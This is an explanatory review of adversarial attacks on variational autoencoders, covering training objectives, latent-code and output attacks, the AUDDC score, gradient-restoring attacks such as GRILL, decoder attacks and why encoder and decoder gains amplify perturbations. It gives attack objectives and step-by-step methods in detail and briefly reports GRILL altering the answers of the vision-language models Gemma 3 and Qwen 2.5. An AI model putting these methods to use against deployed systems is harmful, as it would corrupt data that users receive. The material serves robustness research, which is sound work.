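# Adversarial attacks on variational autoencoders and certificates of their robustness

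## What is a variational autoencoder, and what does it mean to attack one?

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks. One compresses an input, usually an image, into a short list of partly random numbers, and the other rebuilds the input from that list. An adversarial attack on a VAE is a small, deliberately chosen change to the input that makes the rebuilt version badly wrong. In *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019) give an example from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. They computed a distortion to add to a picture of the actor Hugh Jackman, with a picture of the fashion editor Anna Wintour as the target. When they fed the distorted picture to an ordinary VAE, the rebuilt face looked substantially like Wintour's.

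Researchers already knew of such attacks on classifiers, networks that assign an input to one of several classes. *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (Tabacof, Tavares and Valle, 2016) and *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) extended these attacks to autoencoders at about the same time.

### Encoder, latent code, decoder

Kingma and Welling introduced the variational autoencoder in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). Its first network, the encoder, takes an input x and outputs two vectors, a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). These define a diagonal Gaussian over latent codes, which is a bell-shaped distribution whose coordinates are independent of each other. The model draws a latent code z from this distribution, and the second network, the decoder g, turns z into the reconstruction g(z).

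The code is much shorter than the input. Tabacof and colleagues used a code of 20 numbers for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and 100 for SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers. Because the model draws the code at random, passing the same photograph through the VAE twice gives two slightly different reconstructions.

The randomness comes from the underlying statistical model, in which each data point x is generated in two steps. First, a code z is drawn from a fixed distribution called the prior, and then x is drawn from a distribution that the decoder defines around g(z). The prior is normally the standard Gaussian N(0, I), with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. The goal of training is to make the observed data probable by raising log p(x) for every training input. But p(x) is an integral over all possible codes, and it can't feasibly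 be computed when the integrand contains a neural network. The encoder gets around this by picking out, for each x, the codes that could plausibly have produced it.

### The training objective

The objective needs a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(q ‖ p) is the average of log q(z) − log p(z) over codes drawn from q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. If q(z | x) stands for the encoder's Gaussian and p(z | x) for the true distribution of codes given x, then

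log p(x) = L(x) + KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x) ),

L(x) = E[ log p(x | z) ] − KL( q(z | x) ‖ N(0, I) ),

where E averages over codes from the encoder. Since the divergence in the first line cannot be negative, L(x) can never exceed log p(x), which is why it has the name evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Training maximises L(x) over the weights of both networks at once. The later tutorial by Kingma and Welling, *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019), points out that this does two useful jobs together: it approximately raises the probability of the data, and it brings the encoder's Gaussian closer to the true distribution of codes.

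The first term in L(x) is the reconstruction term. If the decoder's distribution is a Gaussian around g(z) with a fixed variance, log p(x | z) is the negative squared distance between x and g(z), up to a scale and a constant, so maximising it means rebuilding the input accurately. The second term, the KL term, penalises an encoder whose Gaussians differ from the prior. The two terms conflict. Noise in the code blurs the reconstruction, so the reconstruction term alone favours a tiny σ(x). If only the KL term mattered, every input would get the same Gaussian, N(0, I), and the code would carry no information about the input.

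There is one technical obstacle. Training adjusts weights by following gradients, and a gradient cannot pass through a random draw. Kingma and Welling's solution, the reparameterization trick, takes the randomness out of the network and supplies it as an extra input:

z = μ(x) + σ(x) · η, with η drawn from N(0, I),

where the multiplication goes coordinate by coordinate. With a mean of 1.0, a standard deviation of 0.2 and a noise value of −0.5, the code is 0.9. Once η is fixed, z is an ordinary differentiable function of x and the weights, and so is the reconstruction. One draw of η per data point was enough in their experiments, provided that each training step used a large enough batch (100, say). The trick matters to attackers too, because the path that carries gradients back to the weights also carries them back to the pixels.

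The KL divergence between two diagonal Gaussians needs no sampling. Kingma and Welling work out the integrals for the case where the second Gaussian is the prior, and the same steps give the general form. For means μ and m and standard deviations σ and s,

KL = ½ Σⱼ [ (σⱼ² + (μⱼ − mⱼ)²) / sⱼ² − 1 − log(σⱼ² / sⱼ²) ],

with j running over the latent coordinates. Setting m = 0 and s = 1 gives back the KL term of the training objective. In an attack the second Gaussian is usually the encoder's output for some target image, and the formula then measures how far the attacker still has to go.

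The KL divergence between two Gaussians depends strongly on their widths. In one dimension, two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means 2 apart have a divergence of 2. If both standard deviations shrink to 0.1 and the means stay the same, the divergence is 200. The order also matters. With equal means, the divergence from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 to one with standard deviation 0.1 is about 47, and in the other direction it is about 1.8. So KL is not a distance in the everyday sense, and a large value can reflect narrow Gaussians as much as distant ones.

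### Measuring a change

Calling a perturbation d "small" requires a norm, which measures the size of a vector as a single number. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among the entries. For d = (3, −4), the ℓ2 norm is 5 and the ℓ∞ norm is 4.

Limits on the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms allow quite different changes to an image. Adding 0.1 to each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ2 norm of 2.8. An ℓ2 budget of 2.8 would also allow turning seven black pixels white, which an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 forbids. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (Barrett, Camuto and colleagues, 2022) bounds the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation, while *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) bounds the ℓ∞ norm, so their guarantees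 cover very different perturbations even when the budget is 0.1 in both.

The other quantity that recurs throughout the subject is the Lipschitz constant of a function f. It is the smallest number M for which

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖₂ ≤ M ‖x₁ − x₂‖₂

holds for every pair of inputs. The function f(x) = 3x has Lipschitz constant 3, so inputs 0.1 apart give outputs 0.3 apart. (The function x² has no such constant, because its slope grows without limit.) A VAE has three of them that matter here: a for the decoder, b for the encoder mean and c for the encoder standard deviation. If a is 10, a shift of 0.5 in the latent code moves the reconstruction by at most 5. "At most" is important, since the constant describes the worst pair of points anywhere in the space, and a network may be far gentler around the inputs it actually meets.

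### What the attacker can do

In the usual threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows and controls, the attacker has a copy of the trained VAE and can compute gradients through it, but can change only the input. Tabacof and colleagues, for example, keep the encoder's parameters fixed throughout the attack. In the scenario of Kos and colleagues, one user transmits a latent code to another, and the attacker cannot control that code directly. The attacker also doesn't choose the noise η, so a useful perturbation has to work for most draws of η.

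Researchers limit the change to the input, d, in one of two ways. Tabacof and colleagues penalise larger distortions by adding the size of d, multiplied by a weight, to the quantity that the attacker minimises. They also require every pixel to stay within the valid range. Barrett and colleagues instead allow any d whose norm is at most a fixed limit, written ρ here. They prefer this because it makes comparisons between models more consistent, whereas a penalty lets the attacker use a larger distortion on a model that is harder to attack.

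A targeted attacker wants a particular output, as in the Wintour example, while an untargeted attacker only wants to make the reconstruction as wrong as the budget allows. Kos and colleagues add that a targeted attack requires a VAE that can normally reconstruct the kind of image the attacker wants, since an attacker cannot steer a decoder towards an image it is unable to produce. The target can belong to the same class as the input, and they mention a forger who wants the same handwritten digits in another style. The attacker also does not need the training data, and a few examples of the desired kind may be enough.

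### Why success has no yes-or-no test

An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes the label, so it can be scored by the smallest distortion that does so. An autoencoder outputs a whole image, and Tabacof and colleagues write that there are "no clear-cut success criteria" for a reconstruction, and therefore none for an attack on it. So they ran their attack with 100 different weights on the distortion, rather than a single setting, for each of 25 pairs of original and target images. For each run, they recorded how close the output came to the target and how much the input had changed.

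They ran the same protocol on classifiers, and the result suggests that the sharp threshold there is partly an artefact of the last layer. As distortion increases, the probability of the wrong class jumps suddenly, but its logit, a rescaling of the probability that undoes the network's final squashing step, rises in proportion to the distortion. The last layer of a classifier thus turns a gradual change into an abrupt one, and an autoencoder has no layer that does this to its whole output.

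A second difficulty is that some change in the output is unavoidable. Barrett and colleagues note that any change to the input will almost surely alter the reconstruction, because the encoder and decoder work with continuous quantities, and that the reconstruction varies from draw to draw even when the input is unchanged. A standard of robustness therefore can't require the output to stay exactly the same.

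Researchers have used several substitutes. Kos and colleagues suggest that an attacker who needs only one good result can pick it by eye, and they use a classifier to judge attacks in bulk. Willetts and colleagues report the final value of the attacker's objective and how probable the target image is given the attacked code. *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle, 2018) uses a graded score, AUDDC, on which a higher value means more resistance.

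These measures can disagree, as the Jackman example shows. When Willetts and colleagues ran the same attack on a VAE trained with an extra penalty, the reconstruction did not look like Wintour, but it was not a good picture of Jackman either. The targeted attack failed, yet a user of that model would still have received the wrong image.

### Who would be harmed

Attacks on VAEs most directly threaten people who receive or store compressed data. Kos and colleagues describe two people who share a VAE and send each other latent codes to save bandwidth. An attacker puts a slightly altered picture of a kitten on a web page, the sender passes it on, and the receiver's decoder produces a request to send money to the attacker's bank account. The same could happen with images compressed to disk and opened later, or with surveillance footage compressed before analysis. The scenario is plausible but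 hypothetical, and the group attacked VAEs trained on standard image datasets, not a deployed compression scheme.

Other systems use the latent code rather than the reconstruction. Some reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn to act by trial and error, observe their surroundings through a VAE's encoder, so an attack that corrupts the code also corrupts what the agent observes. When Willetts and colleagues attacked an ordinary VAE with targets from a different class, the accuracy of a classifier reading its codes fell from 72% to 15% on SVHN, and from 57% to 16% on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR10. Their attack penalised distortion but didn't cap it, so these figures don't measure accuracy at any fixed budget.

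A VAE can also serve as a defence, by reconstructing a suspect input and giving the classifier the cleaned-up version. *A look at adversarial attacks on radio waveforms from discrete latent space* (2025) reports that a VQ-VAE, a relative of the VAE whose codes come from a finite set, substantially weakened attacks on a classifier of radio signals. *Causal AI-Driven Secure mmWave Beam Alignment with Defensive Variational Autoencoders* (2026) describes a VAE, trained on clean and attacked signal-strength readings, that cleans the readings before another network chooses a radio beam's direction. If the VAE used as a defence is easy to attack, an adversary who knows about it can target the VAE.

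Wireless networks also use VAEs for channel estimation, which means working out how a signal changes between transmitter and receiver. Xu and colleagues cite one such system, FIRE, and later work by other researchers that subjected VAEs in wireless systems to practical attacks.

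## How are the attacks made, and how well do they work?

To attack a VAE, an attacker optimizes the input's pixels while keeping the network's weights fixed. The attacker chooses an objective, computes its gradient with respect to the perturbation d, moves d a small step along the gradient, and repeats. Some attacks compute the objective from the latent code and others from the reconstruction, and this choice can determine whether a model looks robust.

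### Matching the target's latent code

Tabacof and colleagues began with the obvious objective, the distance between the reconstruction and the target image. Minimising it only blurred the reconstruction. They then moved the comparison to the latent code, the narrowest point of the network, and solved

minimise over d: KL( q(z | x + d) ‖ q(z | x_t) ) + λ‖d‖,

where x_t is the target image, λ is the weight on the distortion, and every pixel of x + d must stay within its valid range. For ordinary autoencoders, whose codes are not random, they replaced the KL divergence with the ℓ2 distance between the two codes.

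The decoder does not appear in this objective. The attacker encodes the target once, and each step then needs only a forward pass through the encoder and a gradient back to the pixels. If the two Gaussians match, the decoder receives the same codes it would receive for the target, so it produces the target's reconstruction.

A code with a single coordinate shows how the terms interact. Suppose the encoder gives the original image a mean of 0 and the target a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. The divergence is then ½ · 2² / 0.2² = 50. Suppose also that the most efficient perturbation moves the mean by 1 for each unit of distortion and leaves the standard deviation alone. With a distortion of size t, the attacker minimises

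12.5 (2 − t)² + λt.

With λ = 5, the slope at t = 0 is −50 + 5 = −45, so a gradient step of size 0.01 raises t to 0.45. The slope there is −33.75, and the next step raises t to about 0.79. Each step closes a quarter of the remaining gap to t = 1.8, where the slope is zero, the mean is 1.8, and the divergence has fallen from 50 to 0.5. The attacker stops short of the target because moving closer would increase the distortion penalty more than it would reduce the divergence. With λ = 25, the search ends halfway to the target, at t = 1, with a divergence of 12.5. With λ = 50 or more, it stays at t = 0.

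The same λ can affect attacks on two models differently. If both standard deviations were 1, the objective would be 0.5 (2 − t)² + λt, and λ = 5 would stop the attack, although the means are as far apart as before. Barrett and colleagues minimise the same divergence under their fixed budget, ‖d‖₂ ≤ ρ, so with ρ = 1 the attacker in the example moves the mean to 1 in both cases.

### A near-linear trade-off

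Tabacof and colleagues kept the penalty and varied it from 2⁻²⁰ to 2²⁰ for each of their 25 image pairs. They averaged each measurement over 100 random reconstructions, then scaled the input distortion and the output's distance from the target to run from 0 to 1. A distortion of 1 equals the distance between the original and the target, which is enough to turn one image into the other. On the output scale, 1 is the unattacked reconstruction's distance from the target, and 0 is the distance of the target's own reconstruction.

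Distortions of the size that fools a classifier left the reconstructions essentially unchanged. As the distortion grew, the output moved toward the target roughly in proportion, until the latent code matched the target's and further distortion had no benefit. This happened well before a distortion of 1, so the attack needed less distortion than replacing the original with the target. The researchers had hoped that the distance between output and target would drop suddenly at some small distortion, but it didn't. By tuning λ by hand, they did find compromises where the input still resembled the original and the reconstruction resembled the target.

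VAEs resisted the attacks slightly better than deterministic autoencoders did, and models trained on MNIST resisted them much better than models trained on SVHN. Tabacof and colleagues concluded that autoencoders are much more robust than classifiers. However, they tested only one kind of attack, on small networks, and the attacker had the demanding goal of making the model output a particular image.

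### Through a classifier, the output or the code

Kos and colleagues compared three objectives, mostly on VAE-GANs. A VAE-GAN is a VAE trained with an extra network that classifies images as real or fake, which makes the reconstructions sharper. For each objective, they minimized a loss plus λ times the size of the distortion, using 1,000 steps of Adam, a common gradient method. They also tried the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack from research on classifiers, but the longer optimization worked much better.

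The classifier attack reduces the problem to fooling a classifier, which researchers already knew how to do. The attacker freezes the VAE-GAN, trains a classifier on its latent codes, and perturbs the input until the classifier assigns it the desired class. On MNIST, the attack cut the classifier's accuracy from 98% to 0%, and the classifier always predicted the attacker's target digit, yet many of the reconstructions did not show that digit. Kos and colleagues attribute this to the classifier confidently misclassifying codes far from any training example, which the decoder cannot turn into a plausible image. On SVHN, they found no value of λ for which the attack was effective.

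The output attack uses the VAE's training loss, but changes the reconstruction term to compare the output for x + d with the reconstruction of the target. Each step therefore needs a pass through the decoder as well as the encoder. The latent attack minimises the ℓ2 distance between the encoder's mean for x + d and a target code, which can be the code of a single image or, on MNIST, the average code of a whole class.

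| Attack | Mean ℓ2 distortion, MNIST | Mean ℓ2 distortion, SVHN | Seconds per 1,000 examples, MNIST | Seconds per 1,000 examples, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 3.36 | 1.77 | 277 | 274 |
| Output | 3.68 | 2.36 | 734 | 895 |
| Latent | 2.96 | 2.80 | 236 | 242 |

The distortions mean little without the success rates, since the smallest in the table, 1.77, comes from the classifier attack that did not work on SVHN. To measure success across many reconstructions, Kos and colleagues encoded each one again and gave the new code to the classifier. They counted how often the label differed from the original's and how often it matched the attacker's target.

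On MNIST, the latent and output attacks scored the same when they had the same target images. On SVHN, with a picture of a zero as the target, about 85 of 100 reconstructions were convincing zeros after the latent attack and about 5 after the output attack. On CelebA, the output attack gave better results with slightly less distortion (8.98 against 9.78). Neither attack was consistently stronger, although Kos and colleagues call the latent attack the best overall.

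These perturbations were visible. An ℓ2 norm of 2.96 on an MNIST digit corresponds to a typical change of about 0.1 per pixel, a tenth of the range from black to white. But random noise of the same size did not significantly change the MNIST reconstructions, so the attacks worked because of the direction of the perturbations. In the main experiments, the decoder received the encoder's mean rather than a randomly sampled code. When Kos and colleagues sampled codes instead, most of the attacks still succeeded.

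Kos and colleagues succeeded with the output attack, whereas Tabacof and colleagues reported that it failed. Part of the reason may be that Tabacof and colleagues aimed at the target image itself, while Kos and colleagues aimed at its reconstruction, which the decoder can certainly produce. The two groups also used different networks, and nobody has isolated the cause.

### AUDDC and the case of DRAW

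In *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle reduced the trade-off curve to a single number, the area under the distortion–distortion curve (AUDDC). Each value of λ gives one point on the curve, with the distortion of the input on one axis and the remaining distance to the target on the other, and straight lines join the points. Both axes run from 0 to 1 as before, and the published scores are the area multiplied by 100.

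If the output approaches the target in a straight line and reaches it at a distortion of 0.5, the area under the curve is a triangle with base 0.5 and height 1, so the score is 25. A score of 100 means no attack made any progress.

The experiment had 72 treatments, one for each combination of six models, three datasets, two sizes of latent code and two points of attack (the latent code or the output). For each treatment, the group attacked 20 image pairs with 51 values of λ, and averaged 128 runs for every point because the codes are random. They used the L-BFGS-B optimizer, which estimates the curvature of the objective and keeps the pixels within their limits.

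One of the six models was a VAE with fully connected layers, and another was a VAE with convolutional layers. The other four were versions of DRAW, a recurrent VAE that builds up its output over several steps. DRAW can use an attention mechanism that restricts each step to a small window of the image. The scores below are averages over both code sizes.

| Model | Latent attack: MNIST | SVHN | CelebA | Output attack: MNIST | SVHN | CelebA |
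|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected VAE | 27 | 19 | 31 | 35 | 19 | 27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 35 | 18 | 28 | 56 | 19 | 24 |
| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 27 | 9 | 21 | 38 | 13 | 31 |
| DRAW, 1 step, attention | 35 | 27 | 36 | 48 | 27 | 35 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 71 | 74 | 81 | 29 | 21 | 29 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, attention | 91 | 96 | 97 | 69 | 34 | 40 |

DRAW with 16 steps and attention appears almost immune to the latent attack, scoring 91–97, but it scores only 34–69 against the output attack. Without attention, the drop is even larger, from 71–81 to 21–29.

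An attacker can use whichever attack works better, so the lower of a model's two scores is the one that matters. By that measure, 16-step DRAW without attention scores 29, 21 and 29 on the three datasets, hardly better than the plain VAE's 27, 19 and 27. With attention it scores 69, 34 and 40, a real advantage but far smaller than the latent attack suggested. The group concluded that recurrence and attention both make DRAW more resistant, but it also averaged the two attacks, which hides how small these gains are against the stronger one.

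Inspection of the images also showed that no attack rebuilt the target convincingly without immediately visible distortion of the input. The report's claim that CelebA was the hardest dataset to attack holds only for the latent attack. Over all attacks, MNIST was harder than CelebA, scoring 47 to CelebA's 40.

### Attacks without a target

An attacker who only wants to ruin the reconstruction needs no target image. Kos and colleagues tried such an attack by rewarding distance from the original latent code while penalizing distortion as usual. Because that distance can always grow, their loss had no minimum, and the search usually failed to produce a reasonable adversarial example. Setting a fixed limit on distortion removes this problem.

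Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, introduced the maximum damage attack, which in its budgeted form is

maximise over ‖d‖₂ ≤ ρ: ‖ g( μ(x + d) + σ(x + d) · η ) − g( μ(x) ) ‖₂.

It compares the attacked reconstruction with the decoder's output for the unperturbed mean. Barrett and colleagues use a variant that compares two random reconstructions, one for x + d and one for x.

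Attackers usually solve such a problem with projected gradient ascent. The attacker starts from a small random d because, without noise, the distance has its minimum of zero at d = 0, where the gradient gives no direction for increasing it. After each step, the attacker scales d down to norm ρ if its norm exceeds that budget. For example, if ρ = 3 and a step brings the norm to 5, the attacker multiplies d by 0.6. For an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker clips each entry of d to between −ρ and ρ.

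Camuto and colleagues tested whether the attack does more damage through the encoder's mean or its standard deviation. They attacked 25 images for each VAE, on MNIST, CIFAR10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and used the perturbed input to compute the mean, the standard deviation, or both. Most of the damage came through the mean. They capped the perturbation's norm at 10, which allows a change of 0.36 in every pixel of an MNIST digit, so the experiment did not test subtle perturbations.

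The name "maximum damage" has since gained a second meaning. *Adversarial Robustness of VAEs across Intersectional Subgroups* (2024) uses it for an attack that maximises the distance between latent representations under an ℓ∞ limit, which should make the reconstruction worse. *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry* (2022) uses a similar objective with an ℓ2 limit, and *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* (2022) maximises a symmetric KL divergence. These attacks do not require running the decoder, but a large change in the latent representation does not guarantee a large change in the image.

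Attacks without a target need a different measure of success. *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) uses an image-similarity score called MSSSIM. An attack succeeds if the score is close to 1 between the original and altered inputs but low between their reconstructions.

Attacks on learned image codecs, neural networks that compress pictures for storage or transmission, can target the number of bits the codec needs as well as the quality of the reconstruction. *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026), a review of the field, describes attacks on each of these and on both together. An attack on the bit count can use up the bandwidth that compression was meant to save, even if the picture still looks right.

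### When the search stalls

An attack may do little damage because the model is robust or because the search for a harmful perturbation was poor. Researchers studying classifiers have confused the two many times. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, describe gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradients an attacker would follow but leaves the harmful perturbations in place. Soon after a leading conference accepted several defences in 2018, they turned out to depend on gradient masking.

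Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, argue that something similar happens unintentionally in autoencoders. They attribute this to the singular values of a layer's weight matrix, which are the factors by which the layer stretches or shrinks vectors in different directions. The same factors scale a gradient as it passes back through the layer towards the pixels. If a layer has singular values of 5 and 0.001, a gradient with a component of 1 along each direction comes out with components of 5 and 0.001. After three such layers in a row, the components are 125 and one billionth.

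In a purely linear network, a tiny gradient would correctly indicate tiny damage, because a direction that shrinks to nothing in the backward pass also shrinks to nothing in the forward pass. A tiny gradient can mislead only because of the non-linear layers, where a perturbation may have little effect at first but a large one after it has moved some distance. A search that starts with no gradient never moves that far.

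Their remedy, called GRILL, changes the objective. In its simplest form the attacker maximises a product,

L = D_latent × D_out,

where D_latent is how far the latent code has moved and D_out is how far the reconstruction has moved. By the product rule,

∇L = D_latent ∇D_out + D_out ∇D_latent.

Suppose D_latent = 2 and D_out = 0.5, and the gradients at some pixel are 0.3 for the latent distance and 0.0001 for the output distance. An output attack has almost no gradient to follow at that pixel. The product of the two distances has a gradient of 2 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.1502 there, nearly all of it from the encoder.

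This helps only if the encoder's own gradients survive. The full method therefore treats every layer as a possible boundary between encoder and decoder, and maximises

D_out × ( D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ₋₁ ),

where Dₖ is how far the representation after layer k has moved and n is the number of layers. Even if the deep layers pass back no gradient, the early ones may.

It is less clear why a product should work better than a plain sum of the layer distances. Where the output gradient is zero, the gradients of the two objectives point the same way, and the factor D_out changes only their length. Any advantage must come from places where the output gradient is not zero, or from giving more weight to images whose reconstructions have already changed. GRILL did beat the plain sum in the group's tests, by a wide margin on the model with the most near-zero singular values.

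They tested five autoencoders:

- β-VAE, which gives the KL term extra weight in training
- TC-VAE, which penalises dependence between latent coordinates
- NVAE, which has a hierarchy of latent codes
- DiffAE, whose decoder is a diffusion model, a network that produces an image by removing noise in steps
- MAE, a deterministic model that learns to fill in missing patches.

The baselines were an output attack and a latent attack, both untargeted. The group paired each objective with three distance measures (ℓ2, Wasserstein and cosine), but did not test every pairing on every model. Most of the measurements are of universal attacks, which use one perturbation for all images. The ℓ∞ limits on the perturbation ranged from 0.025 to 0.05 for NVAE, from 0.21 to 0.30 for DiffAE, and from 0.04 to 0.09 for the other three models. The score was the mean ℓ2 change in the output over 2,000 images.

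The group also repeated the test against a defence that the attacker could take into account. The defence, from *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, moves each latent code towards a more probable region before decoding. The table gives GRILL's gain in output distortion over the strongest baseline.

| Model | Near-zero singular values | Gain, no defence | Gain, with defence |
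|---|---|---|---|
| NVAE | in many layers | 38–57% | up to 102% |
| DiffAE | in the last encoder layer | 14–16% | up to 15% |
| TC-VAE | few or none | up to 13% | up to 35% |
| β-VAE | few or none | little or none | up to 78% |
| MAE | few or none | little or none | none |

When the models have no defence, the results mostly fit this explanation. GRILL's largest gain is on NVAE, and histograms of the gradients on NVAE and DiffAE show the baselines' values concentrated near zero and GRILL's spread much more widely. Ramanaik and colleagues acknowledge TC-VAE as an exception, because GRILL did better there even though the layers were well-conditioned. They take this as a sign that the method has some benefit besides restoring gradients.

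The comparison is incomplete for NVAE and DiffAE, where it matters most. Decoding takes a lot of compute in these models, so the group ran GRILL on the encoder alone and compared it only with latent attacks. An ordinary output attack might have narrowed the gap in results, as it did on DRAW in 2018. GRILL also needs a continuous latent space, so it doesn't apply directly to models such as the VQ-VAE.

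Exploratory tests of GRILL also covered two models that answer questions about images, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. At small budgets, GRILL changed the meaning of Gemma 3's answers clearly more than the five existing attacks did, but the older attacks caught up at larger budgets.

### How much of the claimed resistance remains

The near-linear trade-off for small networks still stands, because GRILL does not overturn the measurements of 2016 and 2018. Ramanaik and colleagues did not repeat the targeted attacks on small VAEs. On the undefended β-VAE, which is the closest of their models to those early ones, the older attacks did about as well as GRILL.

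A failed attack is now weaker evidence that a model is resistant. On NVAE, the strongest baseline found only about 64 to 72% of the damage that GRILL found with the same budget, so relying on the baseline would have made the model look more robust than it is. Earlier results on DRAW showed the same problem, with a score that fell from 95 to 47 on average when the attacker switched from the code to the output. GRILL's figures may also be too low, because any attack gives only a lower bound on the possible damage. Barrett and colleagues cite this history of defences broken by later attacks as a reason to want proofs of robustness.

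The claim that autoencoders resist attacks better than classifiers also rests on a comparison of unequal tasks. Tabacof and colleagues required their attack to make the autoencoder output a whole target image, while an attack on a classifier only needs to change one label. Ruining a reconstruction is a more modest goal, and their experiments did not test how little input distortion it takes.

### Attacking the decoder directly

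All of these attacks enter through the image, so the encoder limits which codes the attacker can reach. If the code travels over a radio link or a network, an attacker may be able to alter it on the way. Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, study this case, which tests the decoder alone. For an original code z, the untargeted attack is

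maximise over ‖z′ − z‖₂ ≤ ε: D( g(z′), g(z) ),

where D is the mean squared difference between the two images. The targeted version minimises the distance between g(z′) and a chosen image.

They assume that the attacker can change the latent code and see the decoder's output, but doesn't know the network's details. But their attack uses the decoder's gradients, which an attacker without the weights would have to estimate. They ran ten steps of size 1, with budgets of up to 1 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and up to 2 on CelebA. A single step can therefore use the whole budget on the two simpler datasets. This makes the search coarse, and a finer one might do more damage.

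Lu and Chen attacked an ordinary VAE and two variants that replace the KL term with other penalties. On all three datasets, the reconstructions moved further from the originals as ε grew. When the target was an all-black picture, the ordinary VAE's reconstructions of MNIST digits were almost entirely black at ε = 1. An ε of 1 is a sizeable shift, since a code of ten numbers drawn from the prior typically has a length of about 3.2.

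To compare models, Lu and Chen plotted image similarity against ε and measured the area between the curve and a fixed baseline. This is an adaptation of the AUDDC, and a larger area again means more resistance. Deterministic versions of the two variants scored higher than the VAEs, the opposite of what Tabacof and colleagues had found for attacks on the input. The difference was 11% on MNIST (0.203 against 0.183 for one of the variants, using the similarity measure SSIM) but only 0.4% on CelebA. Lu and Chen give single values without error bars, so the CelebA result is weak evidence of any difference.

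They also trained a decoder on attacked codes with ε = 0.05. Measured by SSIM, this decoder did better than the original against small shifts and worse against large ones.

The results also reverse for β-TCVAE (called TC-VAE above), whose weight β controls how strongly training pushes the latent coordinates towards independence. Earlier work had found that a larger β makes the model harder to attack through the image, but Lu and Chen found the decoder easier to attack at high β. The SSIM score was 0.084 at β = 1, 0.085 at β = 5 and 0.074 at β = 50. They tested this only on MNIST, with all-black targets.

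## Why does a small change in the input change the reconstruction so much?

A perturbation reaches the reconstruction in two stages. The encoder turns a change in the pixels into a change in the latent code, and the decoder turns that change into a change in the output. Willetts and colleagues argue that an attack depends on both how far a small change to the image can shift the encoder's Gaussian and how much a small shift in the code can change the reconstruction. The gain of each stage is the distance its output moves divided by the distance its input moves.

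### Two gains

For a small enough perturbation, a network behaves almost like a linear map. The Jacobian J_μ is the matrix that holds the slope of every coordinate of μ(x) with respect to every pixel, and J_g is the same thing for the decoder. Leaving the noise aside,

g( μ(x + d) ) − g( μ(x) ) ≈ J_g J_μ d.

The Lipschitz constants b and a bound the two gains for all inputs and directions. At a particular image, the gains depend on the direction of d.

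In a toy example, each image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is 0 in every training image. The encoder computes z₁ = 0.5x₁ and z₂ = 4x₂, and the decoder doubles both coordinates. The encoder's singular values are then 0.5 and 4, and the decoder's are both 2.

| Pixel changed by 0.1 | Encoder gain | Shift in the code | Decoder gain | Shift in the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.1 |
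| x₂ | 4 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |

A change to x₁ is harmless because the reconstruction follows the input, but a change to x₂ becomes eight times larger in the reconstruction. The model reconstructs every training image perfectly, so its reconstruction error doesn't show this sensitivity.

An attacker needs a direction that the encoder stretches and the decoder doesn't shrink back, so a steep encoder isn't enough by itself. If the decoder multiplied z₂ by 0.25 instead of 2, a change of 0.1 in x₂ would change the reconstruction by only 0.1. The encoder's largest gain would still be 4 and the decoder's would still be 2, for a product of 8, but they would apply to different directions, so no perturbation would grow.

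This also explains why Kos and colleagues found that random noise added to MNIST digits had little effect, while an attack of the same size succeeded. Suppose a model is highly sensitive to changes in only one of 784 directions. A random perturbation of norm 3 has a component of only about 0.11 along that direction (3 divided by the square root of 784), while an attacker can align the whole perturbation with it.

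### The lookup-table argument

Willetts and colleagues explain how training could produce large gains by imagining a VAE with almost no noise in its codes. Accurate reconstruction then requires only that each training image has its own code. Nothing requires similar images to have neighbouring codes, or neighbouring codes to decode to similar images. A sufficiently powerful encoder and decoder could behave like a lookup table, with each code an arbitrary label for a stored picture.

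Noise in the codes makes it hard for the decoder to act as a lookup table from codes to images. Suppose two very different images have codes 0.1 apart in one dimension. If the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.01, the two Gaussians barely overlap, and a decoder that switches from one image to the other at the midpoint will output the wrong one less than once in a million draws. If σ = 0.2, even the best possible decoder could identify the source image only about 60% of the time. It would have to output a compromise between the two, and training to reduce the reconstruction error would tend to move the codes apart or give neighbouring codes to similar images.

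The second part of the argument is that training can leave gaps between codes. The decoder is trained on codes drawn from the aggregate posterior, which is the average of the encoder's Gaussians over the training set. If each Gaussian is a narrow spike, most of the space between the spikes is empty, and training does not determine what the decoder does there. An attacker who can push a code into such a gap may get almost any output.

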